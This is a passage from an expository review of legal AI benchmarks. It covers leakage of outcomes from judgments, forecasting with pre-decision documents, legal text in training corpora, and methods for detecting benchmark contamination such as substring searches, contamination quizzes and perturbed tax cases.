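Watson and colleagues report that researchers can rarely obtain claim forms, responses or complete case files, in the Employment Tribunal or elsewhere, which is why most studies rely on judgments. In the United States, PACER holds filings but charges by the page for most of them, so a collection on the scale of CAIL2018 would be very expensive. Much of the evidence never reaches the court's files because the parties exchange it privately and then settle.

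### Privacy and anonymisation

Privacy law limits what researchers can do even with public judgments. British courts normally name the parties in the interest of open justice, though they conceal some identities, such as those of asylum seekers, victims of sexual offences and children in family cases. British data protection law is also comparatively strict. The government licenses judgments for free reuse, so copyright did not prevent Östling and colleagues from sharing their corpus, but they released it only under conditions. Users must work at a university or research institution, and their dean must confirm that the research has ethical clearance. Users must also promise not to identify anyone and must delete a case on request.

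South Korean courts anonymise judgments as they write them, which makes datasets easier to release. The sample case in CAIL2018, a Chinese dataset, identifies the defendant only as "Hu", a common surname. French judgments usually omit the names of private individuals, and since 2019 French law has banned reusing judges' identities to analyse or predict their decisions. A benchmark that tested whether a model could forecast a particular French judge's rulings would therefore be illegal.

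Removing names from judgments seems to lower model scores only slightly. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras replaced the names of people and places in their European cases with general tags, so that "Kharkiv" became "LOCATION", and retrained their models. The best model's macro-F1 for detecting violations fell from 82.0 to 80.1, and most other models' scores fell by less than one point.

The restrictions on the Cambridge corpus partly protect the lawyers' 638 sets of outcome labels from item exposure, but the judgments also appear in public collections.

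## Predicting outcomes from text written after the decision

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from the facts of a case. Reliable predictions would help clients decide whether to sue or settle. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) surveys 171 papers published since 2014. One reported 99% accuracy on French courts, and another reported 98% on the European Court of Human Rights.

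Nearly all of these systems take their facts from the judgment, which a judge writes after deciding the case. Suppose Marsh, the injured fruit picker in the earlier example, tells his lawyer that Dell set his hours. Dell denies it, and a foreman who backed Dell in a written statement changes his story at the hearing. The court believes Marsh, and the judgment records as a fact that Dell set the pickers' hours. It leaves out anything the judge thought irrelevant, such as Marsh's weekend job. A model given this version already has the answer to the main dispute, even if no single word reveals who won, whereas Marsh's lawyer had only two conflicting stories a year earlier.

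### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, proposed dropping the word "prediction" in favour of three narrower terms:

- **Outcome identification** means finding the result in the full text of a judgment. A model reads the whole of *Marsh* and reports that Marsh won, as the last paragraph states.
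- **Outcome-based categorisation**, or classification, means sorting judgments by result after removing the passages that state it. A model reads only the court's account of the facts.
- **Outcome forecasting** means working out the result from documents that existed before the decision, such as Marsh's claim form and Dell's reply.

Only forecasting helps someone whose case is still open. Medvedeva and McBride found that 12 of the 171 papers (7%) clearly used data suitable for forecasting, and seven of those worked from text. Some of the other five used a database in which experts had coded each US Supreme Court case by hand. The 12 papers reported scores between 56% and 79%, far below the headline figures.

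Medvedeva and McBride conclude that benchmarks such as CAIL2018 and LexGLUE's European cases are of little or no help in building forecasting systems, because the judgment does not exist yet when someone needs a forecast. They accept training on judgments as long as the test uses documents written before the decision. They think the most dependable test would be to collect documents from pending cases and wait for the courts to rule.

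Categorisation still tests one of a lawyer's skills, applying the law to settled facts. For example, if a court has found that a man took a bicycle from a locked shed, the model has to name the charge. But a high score is evidence of that skill only if the model can't get the answer from the judge's wording.

### The same cases before and after judgment

People who believe that a state has violated their rights can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court rejects most applications early. For about 15% to 20% of applications, it sends the government a summary of the applicant's account, with questions to answer. The Court publishes these "communicated cases", often years before it decides them.

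*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) used these documents to compare forecasting with classification on the same cases. For each case, a model received either the communicated case or the facts section of the final judgment, and had to determine whether the Court had found a violation. The researchers counted applications that the Court had rejected on their merits as "no violation". They trained each model on older cases and tested it on cases decided in a single later year.

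The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 for two of the three models. One is a simple model that counts words and short phrases, and the other is H-BERT, a version of BERT for longer documents.

| Year of the decisions | Phrase counter, text from before judgment | Phrase counter, facts from the judgment | H-BERT, text from before judgment | H-BERT, facts from the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
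| 2016 | 64 | 75 | 66 | 82 |
| 2017 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 84 |
| 2018 | 66 | 78 | 67 | 83 |
| 2019 | 65 | 79 | 64 | 92 |
| 2020 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 56 |

From 2016 to 2019, both models scored between 11 and 28 points higher on the judgments than on forecasting. Forecasting was possible but weak, with the phrase counter getting 67% of the 2019 cases right, compared with 58% for always answering "violation".

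H-BERT scored 13 points higher than the other model on text from judgments in 2019, but it was no better at forecasting. A researcher who chose a model by its score on judgments would have learned nothing about which was more useful to an applicant. This problem is more serious than inflated scores, because models may improve on the benchmark without getting better at forecasting.

The 2020 results don't fit the pattern, because scores on the judgments fell sharply and the gap disappeared. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length and vocabulary of the cases, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, but found no explanation.

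Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole gap in the other years. The facts in a judgment are slightly longer than those in a communicated case, but cutting them to the same length made little difference to the phrase counter's results. A bigger difference is that a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, whereas the Court writes its judgment after hearing from the government and investigating. The forecasting models therefore lacked some information that isn't leakage.

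Medvedeva and colleagues also cite a study by Branting and others of misconduct complaints against American lawyers, in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate or close each complaint. Given only the text of the complaint, the best model scored 52 out of 100 on a similar measure. Adding background details, such as the lawyer's history, raised the score to 55. Adding the codes that the association's staff had assigned to the allegations, which included the judgment of people involved in the decision, raised it to 70.

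Even communicated cases can't help someone decide whether to apply, because the Court writes them after it receives the application, but they can help while a case is pending. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues) describes a website that uses them to forecast the Court's decisions and then shows the forecasts beside the actual results. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, cautions that these forecasts rest on only part of what the judges will consider.

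### Measuring the leak inside judgments

Few courts publish anything like a communicated case, so Watson and colleagues tried to measure how much the judgments themselves reveal about the outcome. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes over matters such as dismissal and unpaid wages. Each claim's result was a win for the claimant, a loss, or "other", such as an order for more evidence.

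The models received only a description of the claim, usually a few words such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, and the summary prompt was designed to exclude the outcome.

Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law read the same short texts for the 1,128 test claims. They predicted each result and marked the claims whose text revealed it. At least one of them marked 289 claims (26%), even though a language model had been told to leave the outcome out of the texts.

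The students' predictions scored about 51 on macro-F1. The language model DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The best score, 62.27, came from a much simpler model that looked for 5,000 three-word phrases and added up a weight for each one it found. Some of its largest weights went to revealing phrases such as "claimant failed to", which counted strongly towards a loss.

All but one of the trained models did better on the marked claims than on the others. The exception used only single words as input, so it couldn't distinguish "claimant failed to" from other uses of "failed". Watson and colleagues do not attribute the best model's lead over the students to better legal reasoning. The model had also trained on thousands of labelled claims and could have learned from them how often each kind of claim succeeds, while the students' instructions allowed about a minute and a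 half per claim.

To find out how much the best model relied on leaks, the team had DeepSeek identify which of the 5,000 phrases disclosed the result. It picked out 200, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The team then ran three experiments.

| Version of the phrase model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained and tested with only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
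| Trained with all phrases, tested with the 200 masked | 60.85 |
| Retrained and tested without the 200 | 61.62 |

A model given only the 200 phrases, 4% of the total, outscored the law students, so a model can get a respectable score on this task without understanding employment law. Masking those phrases at test time lowered the full model's score by 1.4 points, which suggests that it had been using them. But a model trained without them scored only 0.65 points below the original.

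Watson and colleagues conclude from this last result that the flaw is real but not fatal, because a model will use the giveaways if they are there but can find other signals without them. They recommend that researchers treat judgments as possibly contaminated and check them. Researchers can compare scores on claims with and without apparent leaks, look at which phrases carry the most weight, and retrain the model with the revealing ones masked.

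This conclusion depends on whether the 200 phrases are the right ones, and people disagree about which phrases reveal a result. A law professor and a law PhD candidate separately judged a sample of 30 phrases, of which DeepSeek had called 20 revealing. The two agreed on 73% of the sample. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Someone who called every phrase revealing would also have agreed with DeepSeek on 67%.

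In one of the paper's own examples, DeepSeek marked "unauthorised deduction from" as a giveaway for a win. But a claim for unpaid wages is often called a claim for unauthorised deduction from wages, whether or not it succeeds. If such claims usually succeed, the phrase is legitimate evidence that a lawyer would also use. Mistakes of this kind make the 200 phrases look more damaging than they are.

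The claim that the flaw isn't fatal is weakened more if DeepSeek missed some revealing phrases, because the retrained model could still use them. Three-word phrases also overlap, so a model without "claimant failed to" might learn the same thing from "the claimant failed". And masking can't undo the judge's choice of which facts to include. The 61.62 therefore doesn't estimate how well the model would do with a claim form. This experiment probably understates the effect of hindsight, while the Human Rights Court comparison probably exaggerates it, because that comparison also removes legitimate information.

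### Asking models to "predict" past cases

Even if the summary is perfectly neutral, a large language model may have learned the result of the case in training. Two studies from 2026 examine this problem by telling a model to answer as if the court had not yet ruled.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, gave 100 past American cases to Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. They call these Supreme Court cases, although the one they discuss in detail came from an appeals court. For each case, they set a cutoff date before the ruling and told the model to use only information that was public by then. They also told it to list its evidence with dates, reason from it, and give the probability that the petitioner, the party asking the court to act, would win.

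The team then checked when each piece of evidence had become public. To measure how much each piece mattered, they had the model predict again from many subsets of the evidence and estimated how far adding that piece moved the prediction on average. From these estimates, they calculated the share of the total influence that came from information made public after the cutoff.

In one case, Joyce Hargress appealed the Social Security Administration's refusal to pay her disability benefits. An administrative judge had found that she could do unskilled work sitting down despite diabetes, tiredness and anxiety. The cutoff for information was 29 December 2017, and the appeals court upheld the refusal on 27 February 2018. The model gave Hargress a 0% chance of winning. All five pieces of its evidence described the court's decision, which it misdated to 11 January. After a second step removed this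 evidence, the model tried again and gave her a 15% chance, citing appeals courts' usual deference to administrative judges.

Such cases were not typical. Information from after the cutoff accounted for 11.7% of the influence on the legal predictions, compared with 26.0% when the same model ranked stocks and 58.5% when it estimated basketball players' salaries. Removing that information and asking the model again cut the legal figure to 5.6% and lowered the accuracy score only from 0.815 to 0.813.

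Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that lawyers can predict rulings from precedents and statutes that are public long before the decision. But the model may also have had little accuracy to lose. The score is one minus the squared error of the probability, so a model that answered "50%" every time would get 0.75, and this model got only 0.815.

A follow-up, *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), tested two Qwen models on 100 past cases from the Supreme Court and federal appeals courts. With only an instruction to respect the cutoff, about 2% of the models' evidence on these cases was dated after it. But this method checks only the evidence a model writes down, so it would miss a model that remembers a ruling and justifies its answer with precedents from before the cutoff.

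Carol Luther won her case in *Luther v. Berryhill*, another disability appeal that Zhang and Stadie use as an example. Without search, a model gave her a 30% chance of winning and wrote that a federal court in Minnesota had rejected her claim and the Eighth Circuit had upheld the rejection. With search, the model cited a ruling in her favour by the Ninth Circuit, a different appeals court. The events in the first answer were therefore probably invented, but the check counted them as leaked knowledge because their dates fell after the cutoff. The wrong date in *Hargress* raises a similar doubt, since a model that guessed the most likely result and made up the details could have written a similar answer.

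The search result was apparently the ruling the model was supposed to predict. The check let it through because it was misdated to two months before the cutoff. The correct date would probably have passed too, because Zhang and Stadie set each cutoff at the day the result became public and counted only later information as a leak. The 2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the models knew the answer.

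The study also has the older problem of facts written with hindsight. For the appeals court cases, Zhang and Stadie had a language model extract the factual background from the court's opinion, so the questions may contain clues to the result.

They also tested the models on 90 appeals decided in late February and early March 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models could not have recalled these rulings, but the facts they were given still came from the opinions. The two models scored 0.707 and 0.647, both worse than answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.757 and 0.675 on the past cases. Recall may explain some of that difference, but the past cases also included Supreme Court decisions, which may be easier to predict. Both models are small by current standards. Larger ones might forecast better, but they might also remember more rulings.

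## How legal text enters training data, and how this is detected

The largest AI developers keep their training data secret, so the best evidence about how legal text reaches language models comes from researchers who publish theirs. Three open collections include a lot of law. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) contains 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, and *Pile of Law* (2022) contains 256 GB of legal text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains about eight terabytes, limited to text in the public domain or under an open licence. The table shows the main legal parts of each.

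| Corpus | Legal text | Size | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | US court opinions | 55 GB | About 3.6 million (estimated from average length) |
| Pile of Law | US court opinions | 79 GB | 4.5 million |
| Pile of Law | US docket entries and court filings | 70 GB | 2.0 million |
| Common Pile | US court opinions | 77 GB | 6.7 million |
| Common Pile | US federal government publications | 36 GB | 2.1 million |

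### Court opinions

Corpus builders like court opinions because there are millions of them and they are in the public domain. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that government texts are an important source of newer public-domain writing, whereas American books with expired copyrights mostly date from before 1929. Gao and colleagues took court opinions from CourtListener, the nonprofit Free Law Project's website, which offers them for bulk download. Kandpal and colleagues also used the Caselaw Access Project, which holds nearly 40 million pages of American decisions from the last 365 years. They trained two language models, both called Comma, on a filtered mixture of texts from their corpus. Opinions made up 1.9% of the mixture, and the smaller training run went through each opinion once.

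Training on a judgment usually causes only source exposure, as in the example of the fruit picker in *Marsh v. Dell Orchards*. Some benchmarks, though, copy their questions word for word from judgments, so training on those judgments also causes item exposure. A model that trained on the judgment behind a CaseHOLD item has trained on both the passage and the missing holding, so only the four wrong options are new. CAIL2018 and the European human rights cases in LexGLUE have the same weakness, because the question is the court's own account of the facts and the result comes later in the same document. The judgments were online before anyone built these benchmarks, and the Pile of Law includes about 8,000 opinions of the European Court of Human Rights.

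The Pile of Law contains two million docket entries and filings, which shows that training corpora include documents from before the decision too. This matters for tests of real forecasting. The filings alone are only source exposure, since a claim form doesn't include the outcome, but a corpus that contains a case's filings may well contain the opinion.

### Statutes, bar questions and books

GovInfo, the US Government Publishing Office's website, is the closest source to an official statute site in the open corpora. Kandpal and colleagues downloaded every plain-text document it offers, about 2.7 million before filtering. They give the Federal Register, hearing transcripts and budget reports as examples, but don't mention the United States Code, which GovInfo also publishes. GPT-3's training data certainly included text from the Code, since the model could identify eight of SARA's nine tax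 sections from the text alone. Training on statutes causes source exposure, which usually does little harm when a benchmark item supplies the provision.

Bar-preparation pages enter training data through general copies of the web. The largest part of The Pile, about 244 GB, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A page of practice questions causes item exposure, meaning that test questions appear in the training data. MMLU's law questions came from free websites, so a crawler could have copied them before the benchmark existed.

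**Copied books.** The Pile also includes Books3, about 108 GB of books from a private file-sharing site, or roughly 197,000 books at the average length Gao and colleagues report. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that EleutherAI, the research group behind The Pile, openly stated that the dataset contained unlicensed material already in wide use. A treatise on contract law causes source exposure, while a study guide like Glannon's causes item exposure.

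Commentary such as law review articles, encyclopedia entries and later judgments restates what a court decided. A classifier labelled about 31,000 of the openly licensed research papers in the Common Pile as law, and the Comma mixture repeats the research papers and Wikipedia six times each. Commentary causes source exposure that is hard to trace because it gives the facts and result of a case in different words from the judgment.

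**Benchmark files.** Kandpal and colleagues deliberately included about 3 GB of datasets made for particular tasks, such as question answering, in their training data and repeated them six times. The datasets included WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, so they dropped it from their tests. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI similarly chose to add the training portions of two mathematics benchmarks to GPT-4's training data. When the files include the test questions, this is the most direct form of item exposure. Exposure is more likely when a benchmark has an open licence. The Common Pile's rules would admit a dataset with LEXam's licence, but not one with the terms on Bongard and colleagues' questions.

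### When knowing the source is fair

Lawyers are supposed to know the law, so it is legitimate for a model to have seen some legal sources in training. A useful check is whether those sources would also help with a new client's problem, as statutes and leading cases would. A model that knows *Marsh* can use it to advise a courier who is paid by the parcel, as an employment lawyer would. But the courier's own dispute has no judgment yet. If a benchmark item is Marsh's dispute and the model answers from memory of how it ended, the score will overstate how well the model would do for the courier.

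*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* argues that GPT-4 in effect sat an open-book exam. This is a good objection to ranking the model against human candidates, but a weaker one to using the score as a guide to how the model would perform in legal practice, because practising lawyers can look things up.

Some exposure to legal text in training is harmful even when the test is meant to measure knowledge of the law. A model may have stored outdated rules, or it may have learned the wording of one textbook's answer without the reason for it, and it can get credit for that wording on a multiple-choice question.

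### Uneven knowledge of case law

A model can't necessarily recall an opinion that was in its training data. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. The study drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what it held. When a question had a checkable answer, the models gave false information at rates from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2).

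All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, partly because the questions were not equally hard. Dahl and colleagues gave the models each case's citation and asked which court had decided it. A Supreme Court citation identifies the court, and GPT-4 made no mistakes on those cases. An appeals citation leaves 13 possible courts, and GPT-4 was wrong 49% of the time. A district citation leaves 94, and it was wrong 83% of the time.

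Questions about a case's central holding avoid this problem. No database of correct holdings existed, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and counted contradictory answers, which gives a minimum error rate. In samples of 100 cases per court level, GPT-4's answers were contradictory for at least 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases. GPT-4 still did best on Supreme Court cases, but the appeals and district rates are too close to tell apart.

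The best evidence that models make fewer errors on famous cases comes from comparing Supreme Court cases with each other. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by how central they were in the citation network. Errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of centrality for every model except Llama 2. The models also did better on cases from 1953 to 1969 than on the oldest or newest ones.

Repetition is a likely explanation, because a famous case appears in its own opinion, in hundreds of later opinions, and in articles and encyclopedias. Kandpal and colleagues note that models memorise more when text is duplicated, and they removed documents that shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. That filter removes a second copy of an opinion, but not articles about it. Source exposure therefore probably distorts scores most when items come from well-known cases. An item based on a routine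 district court decision may be safe even if the decision is in the corpus.

The models in this study are several generations old, and newer ones recall much more, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in Demir's citation-only test on CaseHOLD. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Gemini chose among five options and CaseHOLD uses only cases that later courts cited. But benchmark builders can no longer treat the 58% error rate as a reason to assume that a model doesn't know their cases.

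### Searching for the text

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. OpenAI did this for the exams in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. It picked three strings of 50 characters at random from each question.
3. It marked the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data.
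4. It recalculated the score without the marked questions.

OpenAI found no matches for the Uniform Bar Examination, which is plausible given NCBE's restrictions on its questions. But it's unclear how many bar questions OpenAI searched for, because a table in the report gives the number as 400, which is the exam's maximum score.

The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, gave a very different result. OpenAI found matches in GPT-4's training data for 39 of 100 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 25 of those 39 correctly (64%), and 51 of the other 61 (84%). Removing the matched questions raised its score from 163 to 169 out of a maximum of 180, whereas the score should have fallen if memorised questions were inflating it.

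OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its exam results, but the LSAT figures only weakly support this. The model scored 20 points lower on the matched questions, which suggests that they were harder or differed in some other way, and that difference could hide a benefit from memorisation. Some matches may also be false, because OpenAI searched only for the question or its context. A reading passage that had appeared elsewhere would count as a match even if the exam question had not.

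AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* called OpenAI's search "superficial and sloppy". Another newsletter post, Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, calculated that one bar question may contain 1,500 different strings of 50 characters, of which OpenAI checked three. Any one string will find an exact copy of the whole question, but all three can miss a partial or edited copy. If a web page reproduces a third of a bar question, all three will miss it about a third of the time. If a copy of the full question differs by one letter in every 60, they will miss it nearly 60% of the time.

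A search for exact 50-character matches misses translations and any paraphrase that changes something in every 50 characters. For a separate test, OpenAI had MMLU's questions translated into languages including Latvian and Welsh, and a search for the English strings would find none of those versions. Exact matching would also miss the imitations of bar questions that coaching companies write. OpenAI searched only the main body of training data, not the much smaller set used to refine the model afterwards, where it considered matches unlikely.

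Researchers without access to a model's training data can search the web for benchmark questions. For *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) took 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, and entered the first 150 characters of each into a search engine. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer word for word and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, whereas OpenAI had found only about 0.6% of MMLU in GPT-4's training data.

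The two figures measure different things. A page that is online in 2026 may not have existed when a model was trained, or a developer's crawler may never have copied it. Reddy M and Karmakar acknowledge that a question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Their method also suits short factual questions better than legal ones, because the correct option in a bar question is often a full sentence that a search result is unlikely to show in its preview. None of MMLU's law subjects is among the 15 they list as most contaminated, but nine questions per subject are too few to conclude much about law either way.

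### Comparing dates

A second method needs no access to the training data. Researchers compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. If the model scores lower on the later items, the earlier ones may have leaked.

The comparison only works if the two groups are equally difficult, and this was in doubt for both LEXam and the Polish exam. The new group is also usually small. With 50 new questions, as in the Polish study, a drop of less than about 13 points could be due to chance.

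Comparing a document's date with the training cutoff is also a less reliable check in law than elsewhere. A judgment issued after the cutoff may be the last step in a dispute that began years earlier, so the lower court's opinion, some of the filings and the press coverage may already be in the training data. A model tested on a new Supreme Court decision could therefore have been trained on the facts of the case and the lower court's ruling.

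In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found a more basic problem: the drop in scores after a model's cutoff depends on how researchers write the questions. They made two kinds of question from mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. For the first, a language model wrote 1,643 problems based on theorems in the papers. The eight models they tested scored an average of 2.2 points higher on problems from papers posted after their cutoffs.

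For the second kind, Zhang and colleagues blanked out important words in the abstracts of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time all three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On papers from an earlier study, the scores of three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points. Similarly, using a language model to reword a set of programming problems without changing the solutions removed a clear drop in the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Rewording questions about news events reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

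Zhang and colleagues then used OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data, and chose 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first in 31 of the 40 cases with the fill-in questions, but in only 7 with the questions a language model had written.

They conclude that the lack of a drop in scores after the cutoff does not show that the data is clean. This is convincing, since the 40 papers were in the training data by design. It is less clear whether the score is a fair measure of skill. It may be if a model can't connect a rewritten question to the paper behind it, because training on the paper may then not help. But later questions may also have been easier, which would hide a real effect of training on the papers. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility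 to explain why scores rose after the cutoff.

The study includes no legal text, but its two kinds of question have close legal equivalents. CaseHOLD is a fill-in test on copied text, so comparing scores by date should be fairly sensitive there, if someone recovers the dates missing from the dataset. A benchmark with freshly written facts is more like the second kind, so a flat score across the training cutoff would be weak evidence that its sources were absent from the training data.

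### What outsiders cannot check

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives OpenAI's overlap figures but omits the details of the dataset, so nobody outside the company can repeat the search using longer strings, more strings or paraphrases. AI Snake Oil concluded that outsiders could not settle the contamination question with certainty without this information.

The same secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out which version of a statute a model trained on, how often a particular case appeared, or whether a developer bought a set of bar questions for the final stages of training. They also have to rely on the developer for the training cutoff date. If the real date is later than the announced one, some of the items treated as new in a comparison will predate the real cutoff.

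Fully open models avoid these problems, and anyone can search the training data of OLMo 2 or Comma for a legal benchmark. Finding no trace of the benchmark there would not show that it is also absent from the training data of the commercial models that law firms use, which is different. Even when the training data is available, tracing an answer to its source takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues used only 40 papers because that was the most a single processor could handle in a day.

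When training data is secret, evidence of what it contains has to come from the models' answers. Kordjamshidi and colleagues, for instance, suspected that developers had trained on public legal data, so they tested whether models could pick out SARA's original wording from among close rewordings.

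## Experiments that change the rules, facts or names

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can change a test question and see whether the score falls. Suppose a model correctly says that Marsh, the fruit picker, was an employee. If the researchers rewrite the facts so that he sets his own hours and owns the ladder, the right answer changes, and a model that still says "employee" has probably remembered the case. But the changed question may also be harder than the original or have a mistake in its answer key, and either would lower the score of a model that remembered nothing. Five studies have run these perturbation tests on legal questions. The drop in score ranged from almost nothing to 26 points, mostly because the teams changed different things.

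### Picking out the original tax case

Before changing any tax cases, Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models recognised SARA, the tax-law dataset, using the method introduced in *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023). A model sees several versions of one item, which differ in a few ordinary words, and has to pick the one that appears in the dataset. Knowing tax law doesn't help, because all the versions mean the same thing. The method relies on the assumption that a model can identify the exact wording only if it trained on it.

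One item gives four versions of a text about Alice, who is entitled to a tax exemption for 2015. Some versions say "for the year 2015" and others "during the year 2015", and some say that "no other taxpayer" can take a deduction for her while others say "no additional taxpayer". The fifth option in every item is that none of the versions is the original.

Models favour some answer positions over others, and this habit could look like memory. When Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 100 questions with no original among the options, it chose option A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and B, C and D never. They therefore measured the habit first and corrected for it:

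1. Give the model the quiz with four rewordings and no original, and count how often it picks each position.
2. Put the original in a position that the model picked less than 20% of the time, and give the quiz again.
3. Repeat this for every such position and keep the best result.
4. Correct that result for the picks the position would have received anyway.

If a model picks a position with frequency *e* when that position holds a rewording and *o* when it holds the original, the corrected score is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). GPT-4o's range on SARA is 24.5% to 29%, which fits frequencies of 6% for a rewording and 29% for the original, since (0.29 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.245. Gemini 3 Pro's range is 90.5% to 92%, which fits frequencies of 16% and 92%. The top of each range therefore seems to be the uncorrected frequency *o*.

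Golchin and Surdeanu tested the quiz on models they had deliberately contaminated. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets too new for either model to have seen. The models scored 66% to 87% on the items they were trained on and 0% to 5% on other items from the same datasets.

Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) got much worse results in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*. They point out that reworded text often reads less naturally than the original, so a model may find the original just by choosing the most fluent option. When they trained Llama 2 on every MMLU test question, its quiz accuracy rose only from 29% to 33% (guessing would give 25%). After training on a quarter of the practice questions in a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 37%. However, they didn't correct for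 position, and they had replaced the original answers in the training text with explanations written by a model. The quiz may detect only word-for-word copies.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues tried to keep the rewordings natural. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them under instructions not to change dates, amounts, section numbers or legal terms, and to avoid any word that would look out of place in a tax statute. "No additional taxpayer" still sounds slightly odd, and a strong language model might detect that. But a model's strength alone doesn't determine its quiz score. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro calculated tax about equally well, yet GPT-5.1 scored 46.9% to 57% on the quiz, far below Gemini. A gap that large is good evidence that Gemini trained on SARA or on pages that copy it. Small gaps are weak evidence, since GPT-5.2's top score rose from 67% at low reasoning effort to 73% at medium effort with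 no change in training.

### New numbers in the tax cases

A model that recognises an item may still be able to solve it without help from memory. To test this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues built new versions of SARA, called SARA+. They split 272 of the yes-or-no items into 100 that need arithmetic and 172 that don't. For the arithmetic items, GPT-5.2 changed numbers in the case by up to 30%, numbers in the statute, or both. It made the same changes in SARA's Prolog version, so running the program gave the new correct answers without a tax lawyer.

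In the earlier example, Dana, an unmarried taxpayer, owes $5,527 on $30,000 of taxable income. A model that has memorised that answer will be wrong if either her income or the tax rate changes. If her income becomes $36,000, she owes $7,207. If her income stays the same but the statute's 28% rate becomes 30%, she owes $5,685.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models. The last two columns are for items whose answer is a person's whole tax bill.

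| Model | Quiz score | Yes/no, original | Facts changed | Rules changed | Both changed | Tax bill, original | Tax bill, both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not reported | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 | 80 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9–57 | 97 | 85 | 84 | 73 | 82 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 | 81 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2–63 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 49 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 42 | 32 |
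| GPT-4o | 24.5–29 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 10 | 15 |

When both the facts and the rules changed, GPT-5 fell from 98% to 73% on the yes-or-no items and GPT-5.2 fell from 96% to 70%, while GPT-4o stayed at 80%. Kordjamshidi and colleagues read this as a sign of contamination, because the models with the lowest quiz scores lost the least. The pattern is loose, though. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both lost 24 points despite very different quiz scores, and Claude Opus 4 lost only 10 points even though its quiz score was higher than GPT-5.1's.

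Rewording the items barely lowered accuracy. The researchers had a language model paraphrase the 172 items that need no arithmetic, keeping the facts and answers the same, and average accuracy across the twelve models fell from 88.8% to 88.2%. The models evidently don't need SARA's exact sentences. But a model that remembered the gist of a case and its answer would also pass this test, because that answer would still be right.

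Scores also mostly held when the models only translated the case into Prolog facts and a program of human-written rules computed the answer. GPT-5 scored 95% on all four versions of the arithmetic items, and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 98%. GPT-4.1 fell from 94% to 84% and GPT-4o from 92% to 80% when both facts and rules changed. The 84% and 80% are identical to the same models' scores without the program, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

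This result shows that models read the changed facts correctly and make their errors afterwards. It is weaker evidence about memory, because a program also helps a model that is bad at arithmetic. GPT-4o, which the quiz flagged least, gained the most from the program on the original tax bills, rising from 10% to 82%.

### Were the new questions harder?

The drop in scores on the yes-or-no items could instead come from how the false claims were made. Each item makes a claim, such as "Dana owes $7,207", and the model must say whether it follows from the statute. Where the facts had changed, the researchers made false claims by raising or lowering the correct amount by roughly 1% to 5%, so a false claim about Dana might say $7,400. A model could reject a claim of $15,000 with a rough estimate, but to reject $7,400 it has to do the whole calculation correctly.

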